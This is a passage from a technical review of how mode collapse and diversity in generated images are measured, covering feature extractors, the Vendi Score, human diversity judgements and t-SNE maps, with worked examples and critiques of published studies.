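| Real | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Selected checkpoint | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Last checkpoint | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

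The comparison with real training images is much less certain. The selected checkpoint did better in two folds and worse in two, so its median of 0.67 against 0.66 is weak evidence of which is better.

A reviewer found that about 58 per cent of the images in the original reference pool used for the similarity scores, and nearly all of those used for colour, had also been used to train the generator. Koddenbrock and colleagues repeated the selection with 200 images from outside the training set. Epoch 315 dropped to second out of 200 with a score of 0.743, behind epoch 350 with 0.786. The researchers consider the gap small enough to be due to chance, and they kept epoch 315.

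The choice of checkpoint also depends on which network extracts the features. Like DINOv2, three other networks ranked epoch 350 first, but they ranked epoch 315 only 15th, 74th and 112th. CLIP ranked epoch 485 first. These differences cast doubt on the exact choice of checkpoint, but not on the last checkpoint's poor segmenter results.

Lost variety may not be the only reason for those results. The generator's denoising error was lowest about a third of the way through training and then rose on both training and validation images, so the last checkpoint had deteriorated in other ways too. For example, its filament colours were further from the real ones. Isolating the effect of variety would require two sets of images that differ only in variety. The study also covers only one kind of image, and Koddenbrock and colleagues leave tests on other medical images, such as CT and MRI scans, to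 future work.

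## How the feature extractor affects the scores, and whether people agree with them

Most of the scores described so far are computed from feature vectors, so they can measure only the differences between images that the feature extractor preserves. If two beagles in different poses get almost the same vector, these scores will count them as nearly identical. The choice of feature extractor can matter more than the choice of formula. When Koddenbrock and colleagues replaced mean pairwise similarity with the Vendi Score on the same DINOv2 features, their procedure selected the same checkpoint in all eight training runs. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP changed which checkpoint it selected.

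Changing the extractor can even reverse a comparison. Suppose each vector has three parts at right angles to one another: one that all beagles share, one for the individual dog and one for the background. The parts for two different dogs, or two different backgrounds, have a similarity of 0. The three parts make up 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the vector's squared length in network A, and 50, 40 and 10 per cent in network B. The mean pairwise similarities are then as follows.

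| Images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Different dogs, different backgrounds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Same dog, different backgrounds | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Different dogs, same background | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both networks rate the first set as the most varied, but they disagree about which of the other two comes next.

### What each extractor preserves

What a network preserves depends largely on its training task.

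| Extractor | Training task | Differences it tends to preserve | Differences it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception and other classifiers | Sort photographs into fixed classes | Which class of object is most prominent | Variation within a class |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | The main objects | Texture and detail that captions leave out |
| DINOv2 | Match different views of the same image, without labels | Overall layout and the main objects | Changes of crop and colour |
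| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | Textures and shapes across the whole image | The kind of object |
| SSCD | Recognise altered copies | Composition | Changes of brightness and colour |
| Re-identification networks | Decide whether two images show the same individual | Which individual it is | Changes in the same individual |

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image most affect the Fréchet distance under different extractors. With CLIP, these were a few main features, such as the eyes and lips of a face or the bed in a bedroom. DINOv2 responded to the structure of the whole image as well as to its main objects. Inception and ConvNeXt, a newer classifier with many more classes, responded mainly to whichever object they had classified.

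The researchers recommend replacing Inception with DINOv2. Their main evidence comes from more than 1,000 paid participants, who judged 207,000 times whether an image was real or generated. People found diffusion models the most realistic on most datasets, but scores based on Inception often ranked them below GANs. This is good evidence about realism, but the participants did not judge variety.

Distances fitted to human judgements also differ in what they measure. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim, which combines several networks, also captures layout, pose and content. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) computes the Vendi Score from SSCD features because they respond to changes in composition but not in colour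 or brightness. If a generator made the same picture of a beagle in eight tints, LPIPS would therefore probably show more variety than SSCD.

### Do classifiers hide variety within a class?

A classifier works best if all beagles get similar features, whatever their pose or background, but a test for within-class diversity needs features that reflect those differences. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that the features of training images in the same class draw closer together as training continues, relative to the distance between classes. If this continued until every beagle had the same vector, any set of beagles would have a mean pairwise similarity of 1.

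In practice, the features usually remain some distance apart. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) explains that the deep layers of a network cannot freely change the features they receive, which are still far from collapsed. Partial shrinkage makes a loss of variety look smaller but does not hide it. Suppose the individual part of each real beagle's vector is as long as the part that all beagles share, which gives a similarity of 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.50. Generated beagles with individual parts half as long would score 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.80. If a classifier halved all the individual parts, the two scores would become 0.80 and 0.94. The gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.14, but the generated set would still look less varied.

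It is worse if the feature extractor misses one kind of difference completely. Many networks are trained on mirrored copies of their images, which tends to make the vectors for an image and its mirror image similar. If the vectors were identical, a generator whose beagles all faced left would score as well as one whose beagles faced both ways.

Inception's features can also emphasise the wrong details when an image's subject is outside its classes. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that these features are only one simple step away from the ImageNet class scores. ImageNet has no class for people, and for portraits FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where Inception detected things like bow ties and seat belts. For cats, which ImageNet does include, FID was more sensitive to the animal itself.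 The researchers then selected generated portraits so that Inception's top classes appeared as often as they did among real portraits. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, but the same distance in CLIP features fell by only 0.7 per cent, so the images had probably not improved. Varied clothes could therefore make a set of portraits appear diverse when measured with Inception features.

### How well extractors spread out real photographs

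Dombrowski and colleagues tested extractors using only real photographs. They report using 7,000 photographs as queries and finding the closest match to each among 3,000 others, then counting how many of the 3,000 were matched at least once. If an extractor places photographs close together, a few of them will be the closest match for most of the queries.

A separate test measured how often each extractor chose the same match as the majority, using only cases where at least five of the nine extractors agreed. The table shows the results for ImageNet.

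| Extractor | Share of photographs matched | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Inception with random weights | 85.6% | 12.3% |
| CLIP | 83.9% | 89.6% |
| BYOL | 82.3% | 21.7% |
| data2vec | 81.6% | 2.7% |
| MAE | 77.5% | 87.2% |
| Inception | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| SwAV | 75.1% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 57.3% | 95.5% |

The two trained classifiers, Inception and ConvNeXt, were among the bottom three, which supports the worry about classifiers. But SwAV, which learns without labels, did no better than Inception, so labels cannot be the only cause of the poor results.

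Dombrowski and colleagues compare these figures with an ideal of 96.98 per cent and conclude that common extractors are inadequate for measuring diversity. The ideal assumes that every photograph is equally likely to be the closest match, which gives an expected share of

1 − e^(−queries per photograph)

With 7,000 queries and 3,000 photographs, the ideal should be 90.3 per cent. The published ideal corresponds to 3.5 queries per photograph instead of 2.33, so either it or the set sizes must be wrong. If the set sizes are right, DINOv2 falls 4 points short of the ideal instead of 10, and Inception 15 instead of 22.

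Another of their ImageNet experiments does not have this problem. With two queries per photograph, the ideal is 86.5 per cent. DINOv2 reached about 67 per cent and Inception 60 to 66 per cent, depending on the distance used. The choice of distance mattered more for data2vec, which reached 73 per cent with cosine distance but 41 per cent with straight-line distance.

Even this comparison is too harsh, because real photographs are never equally likely to be the closest match. Suppose a single number described each picture perfectly, and that both sets were scattered at random along the same line. A photograph with close neighbours on both sides would be the closest match for very few queries. It "owns" half of the gap on each side. With a queries per photograph, the probability that no query lands in one of these half-gaps is 1/(1 + a/2), so the expected share of photographs matched is

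1 − 1/(1 + a/2)²

For a = 2, this is 75 per cent, even though the features are perfect. The figure would be different with more features, but it shows that part of the shortfall comes from how nearest neighbours work rather than from the extractor.

A high share also does not show that an extractor is good. An untrained network did almost as well as DINOv2 on ImageNet and came first on the other four datasets. It matched images by their general composition, pairing a dog against a white background with a child on a beach because both formed a triangular shape. Agreement with the majority is also an unreliable measure of quality, because similar networks can form a majority by themselves. A majority existed for only 3.4 per cent of the ImageNet photographs, and for almost 40 per cent, no two extractors chose the same match.

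These results are a good reason not to read a similarity score as an absolute measure of variety. Comparing generated images with real ones is still fair if the extractor compresses both sets about equally.

Training a network to tell individuals apart can reduce the problem. For heart ultrasound, Dombrowski and colleagues tested two networks they had earlier trained to decide whether two frames came from the same video. With two queries per image, these networks matched 81.0 and 81.9 per cent of the images. The best general extractor, again the untrained one, matched 73.4 per cent. The two networks' scores are probably inflated because they had trained on the same collection. Even so, their training task required them to preserve differences that a classifier could ignore.

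### Which conclusions survive a change of extractor

Broad conclusions often hold when the feature extractor changes. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found that real images were at least as diverse as generated ones with every extractor it used (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and Inception). *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), which tested realism rather than diversity, found that CLIP and DINOv3 gave consistent rankings of methods for adding effects such as bad weather to photographs, though the distances differed.

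Close comparisons depend more on the choice of extractor. In the microtubule study, the chosen checkpoint's rank varied widely between extractors. It ranked much lower with Cell-DINO and MorphEm, two networks designed for microscope images, than with two general extractors, DINOv2 and the image classifier ResNet-50.

Koddenbrock and colleagues also repeated the selection with features from different layers of DINOv2, with and without their measure of colour.

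| DINOv2 layer | Epoch selected with colour | Epoch selected without colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 830 | 830 |
| 3 | 350 | 430 |
| 5 (used in the study) | 350 | 480 |
| 7 | 350 | 295 |
| 9 | 350 | 290 |
| 11 | 290 | 275 |

Four of the six layers selected epoch 350 when the score included colour, but every layer selected a different epoch when colour was removed. Much of the agreement therefore probably came from the colour measure, which was shared by all the selections and does not use DINOv2. Colour may also explain much of the agreement between different networks on epoch 350, because their scores included it too and colour alone had selected that epoch in an earlier test.

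### What people see when they compare two sets

The obvious way to find out which score is right is to compare the scores with human judgement. For *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people.

They first tested the question on sets of images for which they knew the answer. They chose ten pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as flowers and colour, and generated three sets of eight images for each pair. For flowers, one set had roses in eight colours, another had eight kinds of red flower, and the third had eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour. The first and third sets are equally diverse in colour, and more so than the second.

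Raters saw two sets of images side by side and answered that the left set was more diverse, the right set was more diverse, the two were equally diverse, or they could not tell. When the question did not name an attribute, raters gave the expected answer 30.0 per cent of the time for sets of four images and 26.7 per cent for sets of eight. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5 per cent for sets of four and 53.3 per cent for sets of eight. Asking raters to count the different colours (or other values) in each set before answering raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9 per cent.

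"Which set is more diverse?" has no single answer when the sets vary in different ways, and the expected answer depended on an attribute that the question had not mentioned. The 30 per cent figure therefore does not mean that people are bad at seeing variety. A rater who counts every kind of difference would correctly prefer the set in which both flower and colour vary to the all-red set. But the rater would also prefer it to the roses, where the expected answer is a tie, and might call the roses and the red flowers equally diverse, which is also counted as wrong. That rater would then get one answer in three right, or 33 per cent, which is close to what the raters achieved.

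Some of the remaining errors came from the ground truth. In a supposedly diverse set of chairs, all the raters counted only three or four kinds. The prompts had specified different materials, but some, such as iron and aluminium, looked much the same in the images.

### Comparing the Vendi Score with human judgements

For the main study, Albuquerque and colleagues used a language model to propose everyday subjects, each with one attribute, such as the colour of an apple or the material of a coffee cup. They checked the list by hand and kept 86 pairs. Five text-to-image models generated 20 images for each prompt, and the researchers drew ten sets of eight from these. For each comparison between two models, five raters counted the values of the named attribute in both sets and then chose the more diverse set. Agreement between raters was high, above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

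Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 came out best, and no other model significantly beat either of them. DALL-E 3 significantly beat only Imagen 2.5, while Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did not significantly beat any model. Imagen 3 matched the prompts as well as Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 did, so its greater variety did not come from ignoring the prompts.

The researchers then computed the Vendi Score of each set with several extractors: Inception, ViT (a newer classifier), DINOv2, CLIP and PaLI (a model that processes images and text together). They left out pairs that the raters had called equal. In the remaining pairs, people had chosen the set with the higher score about 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The differences between extractors were not significant.

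The Vendi Score's agreement with the raters rose to about 80 per cent when their counts for the two sets differed by more than four, which happened in about 24 per cent of the data. If that share also applies to the pairs without ties, agreement on the remaining pairs was only about 60 per cent. The Vendi Score can therefore detect a large loss of variety fairly well, but it is little better than chance when the sets are close in variety.

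The Vendi Score is also poor at recognising ties. The researchers checked whether pairs of image sets that people called equally varied had smaller differences in score than other pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was below 0.6 for every extractor. Two nearly equal Vendi Scores are therefore weak evidence that people would find the sets equally varied.

Despite this, the Vendi Score's rankings of the five models did not contradict the human ranking, although some differences were significant in one but not the other. This is possible because the rankings average over 86 subjects, an advantage that a test on a single subject, such as beagles, does not have. If one model were more varied on every subject and the score's errors were independent, a score that was right 65 per cent of the time would have a more than 99 per cent chance of favouring that model on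 most of the 86 subjects.

A classifier can be adequate for detecting severe collapse and still be the wrong choice for measuring one particular kind of variety. In the study, ViT did best and Inception did poorly on the sets with known answers, but Inception did as well as the others on the sets from the five models. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest this is because the models' less diverse sets usually contained nearly the same image several times, which Inception detects well. It fails when the images differ in other ways, for example when the background changes but the animal stays the same.

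### Measuring one attribute at a time

For beagles, "Are these images diverse?" could be split into questions about coat, pose, direction, background and light. A generator might produce varied backgrounds but similar poses, and an overall score would combine the two.

Giving the feature extractor a question along with the image did not solve this. Albuquerque and colleagues gave the combined image-and-text models questions such as "What is the [attribute] of the [object]?" and, for comparison, an irrelevant question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The relevant questions did not consistently give better results, so the models' vectors seem to depend mostly on the image.

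A model that answers questions about images in words is more promising. The researchers showed two sets to Google's Gemini models and asked them to count the values of the named attribute, as the human raters had. On the sets with known answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than people. The test covered only ten pairs of subject and attribute, and its correct answers were taken from the prompts, so it does not show how well the model would judge subtle differences between real generators' outputs.

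*Composing People Together* (2026) uses a measure called GRADE, in which a model chooses one answer per question for each image. The score is the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means every image got the same answer and 1 means all possible answers were equally common. Suppose the question is which way the beagle faces, and the possible answers are left and right. If nine out of ten beagles face left, the score is

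(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) / ln 2 ≈ 0.47

If five face each way, the score is 1. A simple count of the directions would be 2 in both cases.

This difference matters in mode collapse, where the alternatives may still appear, but rarely. Albuquerque and colleagues call a set perfectly diverse if every possible value of every attribute appears at least once. With eight possible poses, a set of 100 images with 93 sitting beagles and one beagle in each of the other seven poses would meet this standard for pose, even though its scaled entropy would be only 0.19.

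Attribute scores measure only what someone thought to ask about. If every beagle has the same tilt of the head and no question covers it, the scores won't reflect the repetition, though a general similarity score might. Looking through real photographs is a good way to choose the attributes. It is best to do this before seeing the generated images, because otherwise it is easy to pick attributes on which a favoured model does well.

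### Raising a score without adding useful variety

*It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a generator's images more varied without retraining it. The method generates four images from one prompt, computes a diversity score, and adjusts the starting noise step by step to raise that score. It also uses a second score to penalize images that no longer match the prompt. The method often worked, but in some of its failures the diversity score rose for the wrong reasons.

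Maximising DreamSim distance sometimes blurred an image, since removing fine detail made it more distant from the others, but not in a useful way. Maximising differences in colour tended to produce plain backgrounds in different solid colours. Maximising LPIPS changed the details already present but did not restore missing content, such as a surfboard that the prompt asked for but the first images lacked.

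The table shows results for SDXL-Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, on 553 prompts. The last column gives the Vendi Score in DINOv2 features after the adjustment. The score was 2.00 before the adjustment, and its maximum for four images is 4.

| Score being maximised | Before | After | Vendi Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour difference | 0.094 | 0.376 | 2.33 |
| LPIPS | 0.643 | 0.852 | 2.28 |
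| DreamSim | 0.249 | 0.763 | 2.92 |
| DINOv2 distance | 0.588 | 0.892 | 3.65 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The colour difference quadrupled, but the Vendi Score rose by only a sixth. DreamSim tripled when it was the target but never rose above 0.49 when another score was the target. Some of the gain carried over to other measures, so it was not all an artefact. Still, once developers have used a score to tune a generator, that score is no longer an independent test of the generator's variety.

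Measures of image quality only slightly reflected the blur. When DreamSim was the target, a score that predicts human preferences fell from 0.263 to 0.243, the largest drop for any target, while agreement with the prompt hardly changed (0.335 to 0.333). Inspecting the images is a more reliable way to find blur.

A Vendi Score of 4.00 means that the DINOv2 vectors of all four images are at right angles, although the images show the same subject. This is also not necessarily a success, because real photographs of one subject would normally share some resemblance. A generated set that scores well above a real one is therefore worth inspecting, but the study did not include real photographs for comparison.

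People did see more variety in the adjusted images. Harrington and colleagues showed participants two grids of four images and asked which had "higher variety", collecting ten answers for each of 80 prompts. For three different generators, the adjusted images beat ordinary samples on 72, 68 and 71 of the 80 prompts. People can answer such a general question when one set is more varied in most respects, but not reliably when one set varies in colour and the other in shape. The results are therefore compatible with the 30 per cent accuracy in the DeepMind study, where participants were also not told which attribute to judge.

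A single odd image can also raise the average distance between images. If three of four images are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0 to them, half of the six pairs are completely different, and the average distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harrington and colleagues prefer scores for the whole set, such as the Vendi Score, and argue that changing one image cannot raise these. In fact, the odd image would raise the Vendi Score from 1 to 1.75, though this is still far from the maximum of 4. In a set of 100 images, one odd image affects only 2 per cent of the pairs, so this is mainly a problem for small sets.

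Preparing the images can introduce differences too. *Composing People Together* pads images of different sizes with a constant value before comparing them. If a generator made the same picture in several sizes, the padding would differ and could make the set look more varied than it is. Generating all images at the same size avoids this.

Counting a changing background around an unchanged object as diversity is harder to dismiss as an error, because the images do differ. Whether this variety is useful depends on the purpose. A designer may need new backgrounds for pictures of one product, but a dataset of beagles needs different dogs. Scoring the images again with the background masked out separates variety in the object from variety in the background.

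Small control sets can show in advance whether an extractor suits the question. For beagles, a researcher could assemble three sets of images: eight dogs on the same lawn, one dog on eight backgrounds, and eight dogs on eight backgrounds. If the second set scores almost as high for diversity as the third, the extractor is mostly measuring scenery and is a poor choice for judging how varied the dogs are.

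## How t-SNE turns image features into a map

Many researchers check for mode collapse by looking at a map instead of computing a score. On the map, every image is a dot, and images with similar feature vectors should lie close together. Most of these maps come from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*.

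A feature vector often has several hundred entries, but a dot on the map has only two coordinates, so the map cannot preserve every distance. The t-SNE algorithm prioritises keeping near neighbours together. It converts the distances between feature vectors into a probability for each pair of images, does the same for the dots, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

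### From distances to neighbour probabilities

t-SNE starts with the distance d between each pair of feature vectors. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.5 gives a squared distance of 1, and a similarity of 0 gives 2.

Each image i then divides a total probability of 1 among all the other images:

p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²) over all k ≠ i)

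The weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on image i. The bandwidth σᵢ sets how quickly they fall with distance.

Suppose image A has only two neighbours, B at a squared distance of 1 and C at a squared distance of 2, and σ² = 0.5. Then 2σ² = 1, and the weights are e^(−1) = 0.368 and e^(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.73 for B and 0.27 for C.

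The user sets the perplexity, which is the effective number of neighbours, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth that gives each image that perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of an image's neighbour probabilities, the same formula that gives the effective number of species in a wood. In the example it is 1.79, slightly less than 2 because B has a higher probability than C. A perplexity of 1.5 would require σ² ≈ 0.28 and would raise B's probability to 0.86.

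This search gives images in a tight group a small bandwidth. Suppose B and C were near-copies of A, with similarities of 0.995 and 0.99. Their squared distances from A would be 0.01 and 0.02, a hundredth of their earlier values. A perplexity of 1.79 would require σ² = 0.005, and the probabilities would again be 0.73 and 0.27. Three near-copies and three clearly different beagles can therefore have the same neighbour probabilities. A tight group stands out only if the set also contains images that are farther away.

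The size of the group matters too. Suppose 20 of 200 images are exact copies of one picture, and the other 180 are all equally far from it. At a perplexity of 30, each copy has only 19 neighbours inside its group, so its bandwidth must widen to include images outside it. About 92 per cent of its probability goes to the other 19 copies and 8 per cent to the remaining images. At a perplexity of 50, the copies' share falls to about 80 per cent, which ties the group more closely to the other images.

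The algorithm next combines the two probabilities for each pair into one. With n images,

pᵢⱼ = (p(j given i) + p(i given j)) / 2n

These values make up the matrix P. Van der Maaten and Hinton average the two directions so that an outlier's position on the map still matters. If an image is far from all the others, the probabilities from them to it are close to 0, but the probabilities from it to them still sum to 1. Averaging changes little within a tight group, where the probabilities are already high in both directions.

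Suppose B and C also have a similarity of 0.5, and σ² is 0.5 for all three images. B is equally far from A and C, so each has a value of 0.5 relative to B. The combined value is (0.73 + 0.50)/6 = 0.205 for A and B, the same for B and C, and (0.27 + 0.27)/6 = 0.090 for A and C.

### Arranging the dots

The dots get a matrix of their own, Q, based on their positions y on the plane:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)^(−1) / (sum of (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)^(−1) over all k ≠ l)

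This is the curve of a Student t-distribution, the "t" in t-SNE. It has heavy tails, meaning it falls much more slowly at large distances than a Gaussian does.

Heavy tails solve what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. A plane therefore has far too little room for all the images at a moderate distance from a given image. An earlier version of the method used a Gaussian for the dots as well as the images. The many weak attractions from these moderately distant images added up, pulling the dots into the centre and closing the gaps between groups.

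Because of the heavy tails, t-SNE can place moderately distant points far apart on the map while keeping tight groups tight. Suppose σ² = 0.5 and the sums in the two denominators are equal. A distance of 0.1 between feature vectors then corresponds to 0.1 on the map, a distance of 1 to 1.3, and a distance of 2 to 7.3.

The algorithm measures the mismatch between P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

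divergence = sum of pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all i ≠ j

The divergence is 0 if the matrices are the same, and it penalizes separating near neighbours much more than placing distant images together. If the map separates two near neighbours, so that p = 0.2 but q = 0.02, the pair's term is 0.2 ln 10 = 0.46. If the map puts two distant images side by side, so that p = 0.02 but q = 0.2, the term is −0.05. The second error increases the divergence only because the values of q must add up to 1, so a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others. Because of this asymmetry, t-SNE rarely breaks up a tight group but may place unrelated images next to each other.

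To reduce the divergence, the program moves every dot a little at a time against the gradient:

gradient for dot i = 4 × sum over j of (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Two dots attract each other if p is greater than q and repel if p is smaller. If the dots for A, B and C start at equal distances, every q is 1/6 (0.167). A and B attract each other because their p is 0.205, while A and C repel because theirs is 0.090. One arrangement that fits perfectly is a straight line with B in the middle and a distance of 0.87 between neighbouring dots.

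A perfect fit is usually impossible with hundreds of images, and Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that for some data the divergence cannot come close to 0. The program can also stop at an arrangement that no small move improves, even though a better one exists, so different starting positions can lead to different maps.

Early exaggeration helps avoid poor arrangements. The program multiplies every p by a constant, such as 4, for the first part of the run. In the example, the value for A and C rises from 0.090 to 0.36, so even the most distant pair attracts at first. In a larger set, tight groups contract into clumps with empty space between them, and whole clumps can move past one another. The program then removes the multiplier, and the clumps expand. In their experiments, Li and Mossel saw tighter clusters at the end of early exaggeration than at the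 end of the run.

Stopping too early can therefore create false signs of collapse. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* shows maps of two round clusters after 10, 20, 60 and 120 steps, and in some of them the clusters look like lines or even single points. The article recommends running the program until the map stops changing, which took up to 5,000 steps in its examples.

### Making and reading a map

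To map a class, a researcher first passes the real and generated images through the same feature extractor. The researcher then usually applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the feature vectors vary most and discards the rest. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions this way, and the documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *TSNE* suggests about 50. This removes some noise and saves time, but it can also bring near-copies closer together, because the small differences between them may lie in the discarded directions.

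The real and generated images must go into the same run. t-SNE gives each image a position but produces no formula for placing new images, so coordinates from separate runs are not comparable. Roughly equal numbers of real and generated images are best, because otherwise most of each image's neighbours come from the larger set.

Default settings differ between programs. The table compares the settings van der Maaten and Hinton used in their experiments with the current defaults in scikit-learn and in NVIDIA's *TSNE*, which runs on graphics processors.

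| Setting | Original experiments | scikit-learn | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Early exaggeration | 4 for 50 steps | 12 for 250 steps | 12 for 250 steps |
| Starting positions | Random | From PCA | Random |
| Maximum number of steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Perplexity usually has the largest effect on the map. Values between 5 and 50 are typical, and the perplexity must be smaller than the number of images. In a Distill article, a map of 500 points from a single random cloud, drawn at a perplexity of 2, showed clumps that did not exist in the data. A varied class could look collapsed for the same reason. Drawing the map at several perplexities and from several random starts shows which patterns are stable.

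The researcher then colours the dots by source (real or generated) and, if there are several classes, by class. The colours play no part in placing the dots, so any separation between colours comes from the features. Three patterns are worth looking for:

- A clump of generated dots may consist of near-duplicates.
- A gap, where real dots have no generated dots around them, may mark a kind of picture that the generator does not make.
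- Overlap suggests that the generated images resemble real ones, though copies of the training images would overlap too.

Clumps also occur in varied real data. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each person, and some people's photographs split into two clusters, usually because the person faced another way, had a different expression or wore glasses in some of them. In a map of handwritten digits, sevens written in the continental style formed a small separate cluster. Generated beagles could likewise clump because they share a pose, and opening the images is the quickest way to find out.

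*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich et al., 2025), a review of embedding methods, recommends using maps to generate hypotheses and then testing them separately. It mentions duplicated samples among the problems a map can expose.

### PCA and UMAP as alternatives

PCA can also draw the map itself, using the two directions of greatest variation as axes. It never places two images farther apart than they are in feature space, so near-copies always stay close together. The scale is also the same everywhere, so readers can compare the spread of real and generated dots. But the two axes may capture little of the variation, so that very different images land on the same spot. Li and Mossel give an example with ten clusters whose centres are all equally far apart. Two axes can capture only about 22 per cent of the variation in these data, and the clusters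 overlap in the PCA map, whereas t-SNE separates them.

*UMAP* (2018) introduced a method that resembles t-SNE more closely. It links each image to its k nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. To set the strength of an image's links, it first subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from the distance to each neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a link of full strength, however far away it is. The min-dist setting controls how tightly dots can pack together, and a high value spreads out the dots of near-copies, which can hide a clump.

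UMAP is much faster than t-SNE on large collections. In the UMAP paper's tests, it mapped 70,000 handwritten digits in 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 seconds for a standard t-SNE program and 292 seconds for a faster version. Speed matters little for a few hundred images of one class. According to the paper, UMAP's shortcuts can produce poorer maps with fewer than 500 samples, and UMAP can make random noise look structured. For a single class, t-SNE with a PCA map beside it is therefore usually the better choice.

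### A texture class with four real images

*ChimeraLoRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used t-SNE to compare ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only four photographs per class. Its method trains a LoRA add-on with one part shared by all four photographs and a small separate part for each. For every new image, it mixes the small parts in random proportions. The rival methods include LoFT, which trains a separate add-on for each photograph, and DataDream, which trains a single add-on on all four.

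The researchers mapped 1,504 images of a class of banded textures, comprising the four real photographs and 500 generated images from each of three methods. They computed CLIP vectors, reduced them with PCA and applied t-SNE, but they do not report the perplexity. In their reading, ChimeraLoRA's images spread fairly evenly over the region between the real photographs, DataDream's drifted away from it, and LoFT's collapsed into "a few tight clusters" of near-duplicates.

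The claim about LoFT is plausible, because in sample images from another class it produced near-duplicate pictures of a camera from a single viewpoint. Counting near-duplicate pairs would have tested the claim directly. If the 500 LoFT images fell into four equal groups of near-copies, about 25 per cent of the pairs would match. Counting pairs for the other two methods as well, with a threshold based on more photographs of banded textures, would show whether LoFT produces more near-duplicates than they do.

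The published scores are not enough to answer the question. One of them compares the average CLIP vector of the generated images with that of the four real ones, on a scale where the real images score 100. LoFT scored 90.1 and ChimeraLoRA 90.5, averaged over nine datasets. But a set of near-copies can have the same average vector as a varied set.

The claim that ChimeraLoRA covers the real region is weaker, because four dots are too few to outline a region. Each real photograph can have only three real neighbours. At any perplexity above 3, t-SNE must also treat generated images as its neighbours, however far away they are in feature space, and these affect where its dot lands.

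A second map showed ten texture classes, with four real and 50 generated images of each. For this map, Kim and colleagues also computed coverage, the share of real images with a generated image close by. They computed it in the original CLIP space, so t-SNE could not distort it. ChimeraLoRA's coverage was 0.93, or about 37 of the 40 real images. The share of its generated images with a real image close by was 0.90. Both values were higher than those of the other methods.

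These figures support the visual impression of overlap but do not measure repetition. If the real images on the map were the ones used for fine-tuning, a generator that copied them would score 1 on both measures. Comparing the mean pairwise similarity of the 50 generated images in each class with that of additional real photographs would show how much the generated images vary.

### Greenhouse plants

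*Automated generation of ground truth images of greenhouse-grown plant shoots* (Ullah, Narisetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a small GAN trained on 300 photographs of barley and 120 each of maize and Arabidopsis, a small plant common in research. For each species, the researchers mapped 100 real and 100 generated images, using 128-number feature vectors from the image classifier ResNet-18. The generated dots were well spread and partly overlapped the real ones. The researchers saw no tightly packed or highly redundant clusters and concluded that there was no severe mode collapse.

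The same paper reports that the generator produced only about a hundred unique images before familiar plant structures and patterns began to repeat. If the generator chose evenly among 100 distinct pictures, a random sample of 100 images would contain only about 63 different ones and about 50 duplicate pairs. The map should have shown many dots almost on top of each other. Perhaps the repetition affected only parts of the plants, or the mapped images were not a random sample.

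A larger sample would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers could generate 500 new images per species, keep all of them, and report the share of pairs that a person judges to show the same plant. With a generator limited to 100 pictures, about 1 per cent of pairs would match, or roughly 1,250 pairs.

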